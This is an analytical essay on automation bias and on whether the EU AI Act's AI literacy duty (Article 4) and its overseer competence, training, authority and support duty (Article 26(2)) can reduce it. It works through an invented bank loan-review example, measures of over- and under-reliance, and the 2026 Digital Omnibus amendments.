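# AI literacy and overseer competence duties in the EU AI Act as remedies for automation bias

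## Automation bias and the idea of training people out of it

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, which leads people to adopt the system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it among clinicians using decision-support software. It persists with newer tools. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. They see a similar pattern in everyday writing, where people who used a chatbot's help shifted their opinions toward the ones it suggested.

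Automation bias is a problem for any law that relies on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. Two duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, are relevant to it. Article 4 requires organisations that build or use AI to support the AI literacy of their staff, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring, to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. A literacy duty can reduce automation bias only if people can learn something that makes them less prone to it. That is less obvious than it sounds, as an example from a bank shows.

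### Two kinds of error

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. The system marks some for refusal and leaves the rest unmarked. An employee reviews both groups, confirming or overturning each proposed refusal and signing off on the unmarked applications unless something in the file worries her.

The system proposes to refuse an applicant because of an unpaid debt, but the file holds a letter from the earlier lender confirming that the applicant paid it in full. The employee skims the file and confirms the refusal. This is a commission error, in which a person follows automated advice that is wrong. Later she approves a loan even though the payslips show an income too low to cover the repayments. The system missed this, and she did not check because nothing on the screen prompted her to. This is an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automated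 system did not flag it.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a much-used definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both errors. The definition describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). The evidence was in the file for both of the employee's mistakes. If the letter had never reached the bank, the wrong refusal would have been a fault in the data, and she could not have caught it however vigilant she was.

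She might also have missed the payslips without an AI system. To show automation bias, a researcher has to compare people who have the tool with people who do not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports such an experiment with software that warns prescribers of medication errors. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8 per cent when the software was correct and rose by 86.6 per cent when it was incorrect. Participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors than participants without the software, and participants also acted on false alerts. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions. Automated advice usually helps or harms in this way, depending on whether it is correct.

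### Why people follow advice that is wrong

The plainest cause of automation bias is that it saves effort. Confirming a refusal takes the employee one click, while checking it means reading the file. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may default to the model's output when a task demands more than they can process. People also seem to weigh the effort against the value of a correct answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis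 (2026) note that people are less prone to accept bad advice when getting the answer right matters a lot.

A second cause is trust based on the system's record. After a year in which most proposals turned out to be right, the employee has good reason to expect the next one to be right too. That expectation is usually correct, but it fails in the cases where the bank needs her to catch an error. Checking also seems less worthwhile as the system improves. If a proper check takes ten minutes and one proposed refusal in five is wrong, she spends 50 minutes on average to find each wrong refusal. If one in fifty is wrong, she spends more than eight hours. Better systems may therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that a capable system's mistakes tend to look more convincing.

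The third cause is attention divided among tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and gave attention the central role. They found that complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of a machine, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Experts showed it as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that operators under a high workload may also fall back on their earlier judgement of the automation's reliability instead of updating it. This is a conjecture,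 since participants in the underlying experiment had only one task.

Knowledge is likely to help much more with some of these three causes than with others. It has the best chance of correcting misplaced trust, because trust rests partly on beliefs that can be wrong. If the employee thinks the system reads every document in the file, when it reads only the credit record, one sentence of instruction gives her a reason to look for letters. Bengio and colleagues list accurate expectations of a system's performance among the potential remedies. The knowledge has to be fairly specific, though, because telling her that "AI systems make mistakes" gives her no idea which file to open.

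Knowledge can help indirectly when automation bias comes from saving effort. A course might persuade an employee that wrong refusals are more common, or do more damage to applicants, than she had assumed, and so make a check seem worth the ten minutes it still takes. It is hard to see how knowledge would help at all when the bias comes from divided attention. An employee with 60 files to clear by five o'clock may know everything about automation bias and still not have a free moment to apply it.

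Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is probably too absolute. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which participants who had heard about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. But to the extent that the bias comes from workload and attention, teaching people about it does not address the cause.

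### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Testing any of this requires measuring how much a person relies on a system. Two measures are in common use. Overreliance is the share of wrong AI advice that the person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right AI advice that the person rejects. Here is an invented month at the employee's desk, with 200 proposed refusals.

| Proposed refusal | Employee confirms | Employee overturns | Total |
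|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Her overreliance rate is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent, and her under-reliance rate is 8 out of 160, or 5 per cent. She decides 168 of the 200 cases correctly, or 84 per cent, by confirming 152 right refusals and overturning 16 wrong ones. The system alone would have been right in 80 per cent of cases, so she improves on it, though by less than she could.

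Now suppose the bank sends her to a course where the instructor gives striking examples of AI systems making mistakes. She comes back suspicious and overturns refusals more freely. Suppose instead that the instructor shows her the mistake this system tends to make, which is counting settled debts as unpaid.

| | Overreliance | Under-reliance | Proposals followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
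| Before any course | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 88% | 84% |
| After the general warning | 14 of 40 (35%) | 40 of 160 (25%) | 67% | 73% |
| After the specific lesson | 14 of 40 (35%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 83% | 89% |

After the general warning, the employee does worse than the system would have done without her, even though the two courses would score equally well on overreliance alone. She wrongly confirms ten fewer refusals but approves 32 more loans that the bank should have refused. One could defend that trade only if a wrong refusal does far more harm than a bad loan, not by claiming that she had become better at telling good advice from bad.

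Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this separation formal in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treat the person's ability to tell situations apart separately. They compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, and divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell situations apart. In the bank example, the general warning changed how often the employee followed the system, but only the specific lesson improved her ability to tell situations apart.

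How often a person follows advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the arithmetic for a system that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three, whose decisions can be 100 per cent or only 33 per cent accurate. With three files, one of the system's proposals is wrong. If the person rejects the wrong proposal and follows the other two, all three decisions are correct. If the person instead rejects one of the right proposals and follows the other two, only one decision is correct.

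*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found this trade-off when it compared AI systems in different roles. A system cast as a devil's advocate lowered over-reliance but raised under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Yet of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. If a study doesn't measure under-reliance, a drop in over-reliance may only mean that participants became more distrustful.

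Both measures have limits. First, the employee may confirm a wrong refusal because she misjudged the applicant in the same way without the system's influence. Many experiments therefore ask for the person's own decision before showing the advice. Some formulas, including those in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, then divide by the number of cases in which person and system initially disagreed, so two studies can report percentages for "overreliance" that measure different things. Second, the measures can miss omission errors. The table of proposed refusals has no row for the unmarked application with the inadequate payslips. Unless someone counts the absence of a mark as advice to approve, the employee could halve her overreliance and still miss everything the system misses.

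### Debiasing the person or changing the task

Psychologists have argued for decades about where to intervene against errors of judgment. A handbook chapter by Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) builds on Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 distinction between biases attributed to the person and biases attributed to the task. People who blame the person take the situation as more or less fixed and try to "modify the decision maker" with training, knowledge and tools, while those who blame the task leave the person alone and rearrange the work.

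The kind of debiasing relevant to a training duty works on the person, and it can be more or less intensive. The bank can warn the employee that reviewers tend to follow the system, tell her in which direction they err, give her feedback on her own decisions, or coach her at length on practice files until she reliably spots the bad ones. Feedback is hard to arrange in lending because an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the bank seldom finds out that the refusal was a mistake.

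The bank could instead change the task. It could hide the system's proposal until the employee has recorded her own verdict, put the letter about the settled debt next to the proposal so that checking takes 20 seconds, or give her 30 files a day instead of 60. None of these changes requires her to have heard of automation bias. Training and redesign overlap a little, since a checklist that she learns in a course and then keeps beside the keyboard belongs to both. But with training, the employee has to resist the system's influence every day, whereas with redesign, the bank or its supplier has to weaken that influence.

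AI literacy is a form of training. Bengio and colleagues list it among the proposed remedies for automation bias, but caution that its usefulness depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting, and that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient.

The effects of training also have to last over time and carry over to new circumstances, which is largely not a concern with a redesigned screen. Retention is how much of a training effect remains after a delay, such as whether the employee who takes the course in March still overturns wrong refusals in September. Transfer is whether the effect appears on tasks other than the ones she trained on. Near transfer would be success on new practice files that resemble those in the course. Far transfer would be success in a different and realistic setting, such as her real queue on a crowded Friday or the fraud-detection system that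 the bank buys next year. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, treat both retention and transfer as conditions for any practical use of such training and set 14 days as the shortest delay that counts as a test of retention.

Far transfer is harder to achieve. In a classroom, the employee knows that someone has planted errors for her to find, but nothing reminds her to look for them at her desk. A general course on AI depends almost entirely on far transfer, because it is unlikely to use her bank's system or files. Can a legal duty to train people change what she does at her desk months later, when the system is wrong and she still has 40 files to go?

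## What Article 4 and Article 26 require

Neither Article 4 nor Article 26(2) obliges the bank to show that its employees catch more of an AI system's mistakes. The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and later amended it through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Omnibus replaced all of Article 4 and postponed Article 26 without changing its wording.

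### Article 4, phrase by phrase

Article 4(1) binds "providers and deployers of AI systems". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank buys its credit-scoring system, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system itself, the bank is both provider and deployer.

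The phrase is not limited to high-risk systems, so on its face Article 4 also covers an employee who drafts letters with a chatbot. Cabral (2025), a doctoral researcher at the University of Minho, disputes this. Article 3(56) defines AI literacy by reference to people's "rights and obligations" under the Act. Cabral argues that nobody has such rights or obligations for a system outside the Act's risk categories, so the definition, and therefore Article 4, cannot apply. The argument looks circular, since Article 4 is itself an obligation under the Act. The dispute does not affect credit scoring, which is high-risk on any reading.

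Under Article 4, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The word "shall" makes the duty mandatory, but they can choose the measures. A bank could run a course or use mentoring, practice files or a written guide. The word "training" appears in Article 4 only in a list of things to take into account, where it means the training that people already have. There is probably a minimum standard. In its *AI literacy questions and answers*, the European Commission warned in 2025 that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions for use might be ineffective and insufficient. That warning concerned the earlier wording of Article 4, but under the current wording, too, a measure that teaches nobody anything can hardly "support the development" of literacy.

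The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. By this definition, an employee who knows that the credit-scoring system cannot read letters has some AI literacy, and so does one who can explain how a neural network learns but has never thought about settled debts.

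Article 4(1) concerns the AI literacy of the organisation's staff and of "other persons" who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. The law firm Linklaters reports in *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* that the Commission takes "other persons" to mean people broadly under the organisation's remit, such as contractors, vendors and clients. That would include an outside agency that reviews refusals for the bank at busy times. It would not include loan applicants unless they operated the system for the bank. The definition of AI literacy extends to "affected persons" such as these applicants, but Article 4(1) does not oblige the bank to teach them.

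When choosing its measures, the bank must consider its people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and the context in which they will use the system. A reviewer with 20 years in lending may need to learn how the system works, while a new data-science graduate may need to learn what a settlement letter looks like. The bank must also consider the people on whom it will use the system. If many applicants have recently moved to the country and have short credit records, reviewers need to know how the system treats short records. The Act does not rank these factors, but they are reasons not to buy one generic course for everyone.

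In 2026 the EU added a final sentence to the paragraph, under which providers and deployers do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A bank that runs a well-designed course therefore does not break Article 4 if an employee learns nothing from it.

Two more new paragraphs impose duties on public bodies. The Commission and the Member States must support organisations' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized enterprises, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance on an online information platform. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of Member State representatives, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives and take European competence frameworks into account. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two examples of such frameworks, one on citizens'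 digital skills and one on AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. If the Board follows them closely, its recommendations may be too general to help someone who reviews loan refusals.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

The law firm Osborne Clarke prints the old and new versions of Article 4 together in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
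|---|---|---|
| What the measures are for | "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level for each individual | No separate rule | No specific level to guarantee |
| People covered and factors to consider | Staff and others acting for the organisation; their background, the context and the people affected | Same |
| Tasks for public bodies | None in Article 4 | Support, practical examples and recommendations |

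Under the old wording, an organisation could fall short of a sufficient level of AI literacy and still comply if it had done what it could, because the duty applied only "to their best extent". But an authority could still test whether the level was sufficient. Suppose half of the bank's reviewers believe that the system reads every document in the file. Under the old wording, an authority could have found this level of literacy insufficient for people who review loan refusals, and the bank would have had to show that it had done its best. Now the bank has to show only that it took measures to develop its reviewers' literacy, with their background and work in mind. The reviewers' mistake is at most evidence that the bank chose its measures badly.

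The duty is still binding. AI Campus, in *EU AI Act* (2026), welcomed the change as a pragmatic adjustment and stressed that organisations must still act. The Parliament and Council justified the change mainly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

In practice the difference may be small, because even under the old wording the Commission saw no legal obligation to measure employees' knowledge of AI, as Linklaters notes. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* reports that organisations did not need certificates and that internal records of training were enough. An authority trying to enforce a "sufficient level" would therefore often have had no measurement of that level.

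### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2), a single sentence, requires overseers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 3 defines about 70 terms, but none of these four. The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the whole sentence as "competent human oversight", though this summary has no legal force.

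A better guide to what overseers need is Article 14, which describes the oversight itself. It binds providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and they can do this by building oversight measures into the product, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. They must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

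- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Competence presumably includes whatever knowledge and skill these tasks demand. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but do not create duties of their own. Recital 91, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, describes overseers as having the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", along with training and authority. The words "in particular" make AI literacy one part of competence. An overseer at a bank surely needs to understand lending too, because someone who cannot read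 a payslip will not notice that the income is too low.

In July 2026 the Parliament and Council removed the requirement of a sufficient level of AI literacy from Article 4. Under Recital 91, overseers still need "an adequate level", so they face a standard of literacy that other staff no longer do. Cabral had already argued in 2025 that an overseer needs deeper and more specialised knowledge of the particular system, whereas other staff need a reasonable general understanding of the systems they work with.

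Article 26(2) requires overseers to have training. The bank can hire people who are already trained or train them itself, and the Article sets no syllabus, number of hours or refresher interval. The vendor may have to help, because Article 9 lists training for deployers, "where appropriate", among the ways a provider should manage a system's risks. The present tense in Article 26(2) may also matter, because overseers must "have" the necessary competence while they are overseeing. A bank could therefore struggle to rely on a course from March if its reviewer had forgotten the content by September. Article 4 doesn't support the same argument, because the bank fulfils it by taking measures.

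Authority is the power to act on a doubt. The vendor can provide an override button, but only the bank can decide whether the employee may press it without permission. If she can confirm a refusal alone but needs a manager's signature to overturn one, it is doubtful that she has the necessary authority. The case is less clear if she may overturn refusals freely but her manager complains whenever she does. She formally has the authority, and the Act contains no rule about such complaints.

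Support is the vaguest of the four terms and perhaps the most important for automation bias. Recital 91 doesn't mention it. Support could mean technical help, backing from managers or enough time to do the work. If it includes time, Article 26(2) covers workloads that make people stop checking. The employee in the earlier example had 60 files a day and needed ten minutes to check each one properly, or ten hours in total. In the ordinary sense of the word, a bank that sets such a target has not given her the necessary support.

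The bank could best defend its staffing levels and daily targets under Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. But that freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing" those measures. The more natural reading is that the bank may choose between hiring more reviewers, sending them fewer files and reorganising the queue, but may not choose an arrangement under which nobody can carry out the oversight.

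The Act is much more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule sets a procedure for checking matches as well as requiring training. The Act has no comparable rule for credit scoring, so a single reviewer can confirm a refusal.

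The Omnibus did not change any of this. The European Parliament and Council amended neither Article 14 nor Article 26, though they did add Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

### Dates, existing systems and fines

The two duties differ in nearly every practical respect.

| | Article 4 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems, though Cabral reads it more narrowly | High-risk AI systems |
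| Who must comply | Providers and deployers | Deployers |
| Whose abilities matter | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | The people who oversee the system |
| Standard | Measures to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | Necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Start | 2 February 2025; present wording from 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
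| Systems already on the market at the start | Covered | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly |
| Fines under Article 99 | No amount set; Member States decide on penalties | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

Article 26 was due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to postpone it by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For many systems, the exemption in Article 111(2) matters more than the delay. It exempts operators of a system that was on the market before the start date from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, so the exemption covers the bank's duties as well as the vendor's.

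Under a recital in the Omnibus, this exemption depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model anywhere in the EU, so it also covers copies sold later. If the vendor first sold its credit-scoring system in 2026, the bank could install a new copy in 2029 and still have no duty under Article 26(2) to appoint a competent overseer, as long as the design was unchanged. The Omnibus does not define a significant change of design, so it is unclear whether a vendor that retrains its model every year would lose the exemption. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

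Once Article 26 applies, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps", the lower of the two amounts applies, so a small lender with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000.

Article 4 is not on the list of breaches for which Article 99 sets a maximum fine. Cabral considers this strange for a binding obligation, and wonders whether authorities will prioritize a duty that lawmakers did not think worth listing. Article 99(1) still requires Member States to provide penalties or other enforcement measures for any infringement of the Act. These can include fines or warnings, so a breach of Article 4 might lead to a fine in one country and only a warning in another. National authorities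 have had the power to supervise Article 4 since 3 August 2026.

The Omnibus softened the literacy duty in Article 4, but it also attached an EU-level fine to that duty for some of the largest AI companies. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, sole charge of certain systems. These include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can fine these providers up to the same €15 million or 3 per cent for infringing "any applicable provision", including provisions that Article 99(4) does not list. On its wording, this includes Article 4. The change does not affect a bank that only deploys someone else's system.

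### The duties at the employee's desk

As of December 2026, only Article 4 applies to the bank. Of the two courses the bank might send the employee on, the specific lesson about settled debts fits the text better than the general warning about AI mistakes, because Article 4 requires the bank to take the context into account. But an authority would have difficulty showing that the general warning broke the law, because it is a measure, it teaches people about the risks of AI, and the bank does not have to guarantee what anyone learns. In the invented figures, the employee made worse decisions after the general warning than the system would have made alone, but Article 4 does not require the bank to find this out.

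If the bank buys a credit-scoring system that first reaches the market in 2028, Article 26(2) applies in full. Before first using the system, the bank must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this of deployers of credit-scoring systems, though it exempts most private companies. The assessment must describe how the bank will implement human oversight, so the bank has to decide at this stage who the overseer is. It must then notify the authority of the results.

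Article 26(2) does not state that the employee who handles each file must be the overseer, and the bank might prefer to appoint a risk manager who reads monthly statistics. The employee would then be ordinary staff under Article 4. But this is hard to defend as the only oversight, because Article 14 describes overseers who can disregard the output "in any particular situation", and the risk manager never sees individual cases. The bank would be safer treating the employee as an overseer too.

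Her record then becomes relevant, which it never was under Article 4. Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an authority could argue that someone who misses 60 per cent of wrong refusals, as she did before any course, lacks the competence to do that. The bank could reply that she still decided more cases correctly than the system alone, and that the Act sets no maximum error rate. That is a good reply unless the Commission's guidelines or a technical standard set one. The bank would find it harder to defend her workload of 60 files a day.

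The duty would not apply to every system she uses. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank moves her to such a system, Article 26(2) no longer applies, but Article 4 still does. Cabral points out that data-protection law may require staff training where a system processes personal data, whether or not the AI Act does. That would partly fill the gap for fraud detection and older credit-scoring systems.

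### Are these debiasing measures?

Debiasing means any measure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment, so whether these duties count as debiasing depends on what they aim at. The term "automation bias" appears in Article 14(4)(b), but not in Article 4 or Article 26. Article 14(4)(b) is about remaining aware, and it describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. It gives particular weight to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, such as a credit-scoring system that proposes refusals.

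This description fits commission errors better than omission errors, because the employee relies on an output when she confirms a wrong refusal, but on the absence of one when she approves an unmarked application without looking at the payslips. A vendor could treat the missing mark as an output too, and probably should, but someone who reads the description narrowly could leave out omission errors.

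There is a good textual argument that the overseer's competence includes dealing with automation bias. Article 14(4) is about the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and Article 26(2) obliges the deployer to assign it, so the two provisions describe the same people. The obvious reading of "necessary" in Article 26(2) is therefore "necessary for the tasks in Article 14(4)". If overseers are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, a person who has never heard of it does not have the necessary competence.

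The instructions for use create a second link. A provider can identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions. Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to use the system in accordance with those instructions. If a vendor's instructions required reviewers to practise on files with planted errors before starting work, the bank would have to arrange that practice. A provider's anti-bias measure can therefore bind the bank, although Article 14 itself does not.

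Article 4 connects to the others through the definition of AI literacy, which includes awareness of AI's risks. The Act recognises automation bias as one of these risks, and Recital 91 makes AI literacy part of an overseer's competence. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the Commission reminds organisations with high-risk systems, in its guidance on Article 4, that they must also train staff under Article 26 to handle the system and ensure human oversight.

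However, the lawmakers knew the term "automation bias" and used it only in Article 14(4)(b), which binds providers, so a bank that only uses a credit-scoring system cannot breach it. The Parliament and Council could easily have added the term to Article 4 when they rewrote it in 2026, but they did not. Their recital on the change refers to the skills to make informed decisions "regarding the deployment of AI systems". That seems to describe a manager deciding whether and how to use the system much more than an employee deciding whether to believe it about one applicant. Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, so reading its contents into Article 4 would extend them to every office chatbot.

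The joint reading is persuasive for Article 26(2) but weak for Article 4. Under Article 26(2), a bank would have difficulty defending its choice of an overseer who had no understanding of automation bias. It would probably comply with Article 4 if it ran a sensible literacy course that didn't mention the bias, though mentioning it would be wise. Article 4 is best described as a general education duty that may reduce automation bias as a side effect.

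Even for overseers, the text supports only a modest aim. Article 14(4)(b) concerns awareness of automation bias, which a vendor might try to satisfy with a notice on the login screen, but someone can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The stronger parts of Article 26(2) may be authority and support, which the bank has to build into the employee's working environment because it cannot supply them by teaching her.

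The Commission's guidelines could settle much of this, since the same part of the list now covers Articles 14 and 26. According to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*, the Commission had already promised that its guidance on high-risk systems would touch on literacy in connection with human oversight. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law, but none for those on Article 26.

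## The view that training duties can correct overreliance

The best theoretical case for a training duty predates the AI Act by almost two decades. In *Debiasing through Law* (2006), the American legal scholars Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein observed that lawmakers usually take people's errors of judgment as given and try to limit their effects. If consumers underestimate a product's dangers, for example, lawmakers might ban it or make the manufacturer pay for every injury. Jolls and Sunstein argued that law can often reduce the errors themselves, by "steering legal actors in more rational directions".

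One of their examples is consumer safety. Many people have an optimism bias: they think harm is less likely to happen to them than to others. Statistics do little to correct this, because someone can accept that a product injures one user in a thousand and still assume that it will be somebody else. Jolls and Sunstein suggested that the law could require firms to give consumers a truthful account of a particular injury. People tend to judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind, so the account counteracts their optimism. Anyone who still wants the product can buy it. The danger is that people who had judged the risk correctly start to exaggerate it.

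This suggests that the bank should tell reviewers about a real applicant whom it refused over a debt she had already paid. An employee who hears only that reviewers miss many errors can assume that she is better than the rest. The danger also applies to the bank, where the general warning about AI mistakes had this effect on the employee. A good lesson therefore has to show her both where the system goes wrong and how much damage it can do.

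The analogy is weaker in two places. In the consumer example the law dictates the message, whereas Article 4 leaves the content to the bank, so Jolls and Sunstein's theory supports the duty only if the bank chooses training that works. The consumer also has a strong reason to pay attention because she might get hurt, while the employee will not lose a loan if she gets a file wrong. The theory does not favour training over other remedies either, since a law that made vendors display the evidence against each proposed refusal would also be debiasing through law.

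### Knowing where to look

The argument for training starts from the claim that a person who does not know how a system fails cannot tell when to doubt it. In the employee's invented month, 40 of the 200 proposed refusals were wrong. Suppose she has time to check 50 of the files thoroughly, and a thorough check always exposes an error. If she knows nothing about the system's weaknesses, she might as well choose the 50 at random, and on average she will find 10 of the wrong refusals.

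Now suppose she has learned that the system counts settled debts as unpaid. Sixty of the proposals cite an unpaid debt, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones. If she spends all 50 checks on those files, she will find 25 wrong refusals on average, without working longer than before.

She caught 10 errors without the knowledge, and would have caught all 40 if the bank had given her time to check every file. But the bank bought the system partly to avoid checking every file. When there isn't time to check them all, as is usual, an overseer needs the knowledge to pick the right ones to doubt.

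Supporters of a training duty might think only that people cannot oversee AI well without training, or they might think that training is enough. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German supervisor, takes the first view. On its *AI literacy* page, it calls literacy "essential" for making informed decisions and minimising risks. The EU's two main data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), recommended keeping the duty on the organisations that develop and use AI, with any new tasks for the Commission or Member States complementing it. The European Parliament also defended the duty in 2026. These bodies evidently think literacy matters, but supporting the duty doesn't commit them to the view that literacy is enough.

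Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about literacy and also mention other remedies, such as holding people more accountable for their decisions and designing systems that keep users mentally engaged. Among legal scholars, Cabral thinks overseers need much more than general literacy, and Jolls and Sunstein treated debiasing as one legal strategy among others. None of them claims that training is enough. Article 26(2) does not rely on training alone either, since it also requires that overseers have authority and support.

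Organisations probably act on the strong version more often than they state it. A bank does so, for example, when it responds to a wrongful refusal by booking another course without changing the workload. The strong version is hard to defend because training people does not give them more time to check.

### Why organisations might train too little

The usual argument for requiring training by law is that a bank may not buy enough of it voluntarily, because other people bear much of the harm from its mistakes. Suppose a course on an AI system's typical mistakes costs the bank €5,000 and prevents ten wrong loan refusals. Each wrong refusal costs the bank €200 in lost profit and costs the applicant €1,000, because she has to borrow elsewhere on worse terms. The course would save the bank only €2,000, less than its price, even though it would also save the applicants €10,000.

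| | Gain from preventing ten wrong refusals | Cost of the course | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | €2,000 | €5,000 | −€3,000 |
| Applicants | €10,000 | €0 | +€10,000 |
| Together | €12,000 | €5,000 | +€7,000 |

The course is worth running, but the bank loses money on it. A duty to train could correct this.

Bengio and colleagues make the same argument about AI companies, noting that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that firms which do invest may fall behind less careful competitors. It is reasonable to infer that companies which only use AI also have less incentive to invest in training, because a refused applicant will seldom find out that a reviewer confirmed the system's mistake without opening her file.

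The Bundesnetzagentur, however, tells organisations that a high level of AI literacy is in their own interest. Both claims can be true, because different errors hurt different people. If the employee approves a loan that the applicant cannot repay, the bank loses money, but if she confirms a wrong refusal, the loss falls mostly on the applicant. Without a legal duty, the bank has good reason to teach her to spot inadequate payslips and much less reason to teach her about settled debts, so it is likely to underinvest in the training that protects applicants. Article 4 addresses this only indirectly, by requiring the bank to consider the people on whom it uses the system.

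The argument also supports liability at least as well as it supports a training duty. If the bank had to pay each wrongly refused applicant €1,000 in compensation, it would run the €5,000 course voluntarily, or find something cheaper that worked better. Some of this pressure may already exist, since the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. But liability works only when victims can discover and prove what went wrong. Refused applicants usually can't, which is the best reason for regulating the training directly.

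Even under a training duty, a bank that gains little from good training will look for the cheapest measure the law accepts, and Article 4 accepts a wide range. The underinvestment argument therefore supports a demanding duty much more strongly than a lenient one.

Supporters can add that a training duty is less restrictive than the alternatives. A ban on credit-scoring systems would eliminate their correct proposals along with the wrong ones. A rule about screen design has to suit each kind of product, whereas a general training duty also covers tools that lawmakers never considered. The duty lets a small firm choose a training method that fits its staff.

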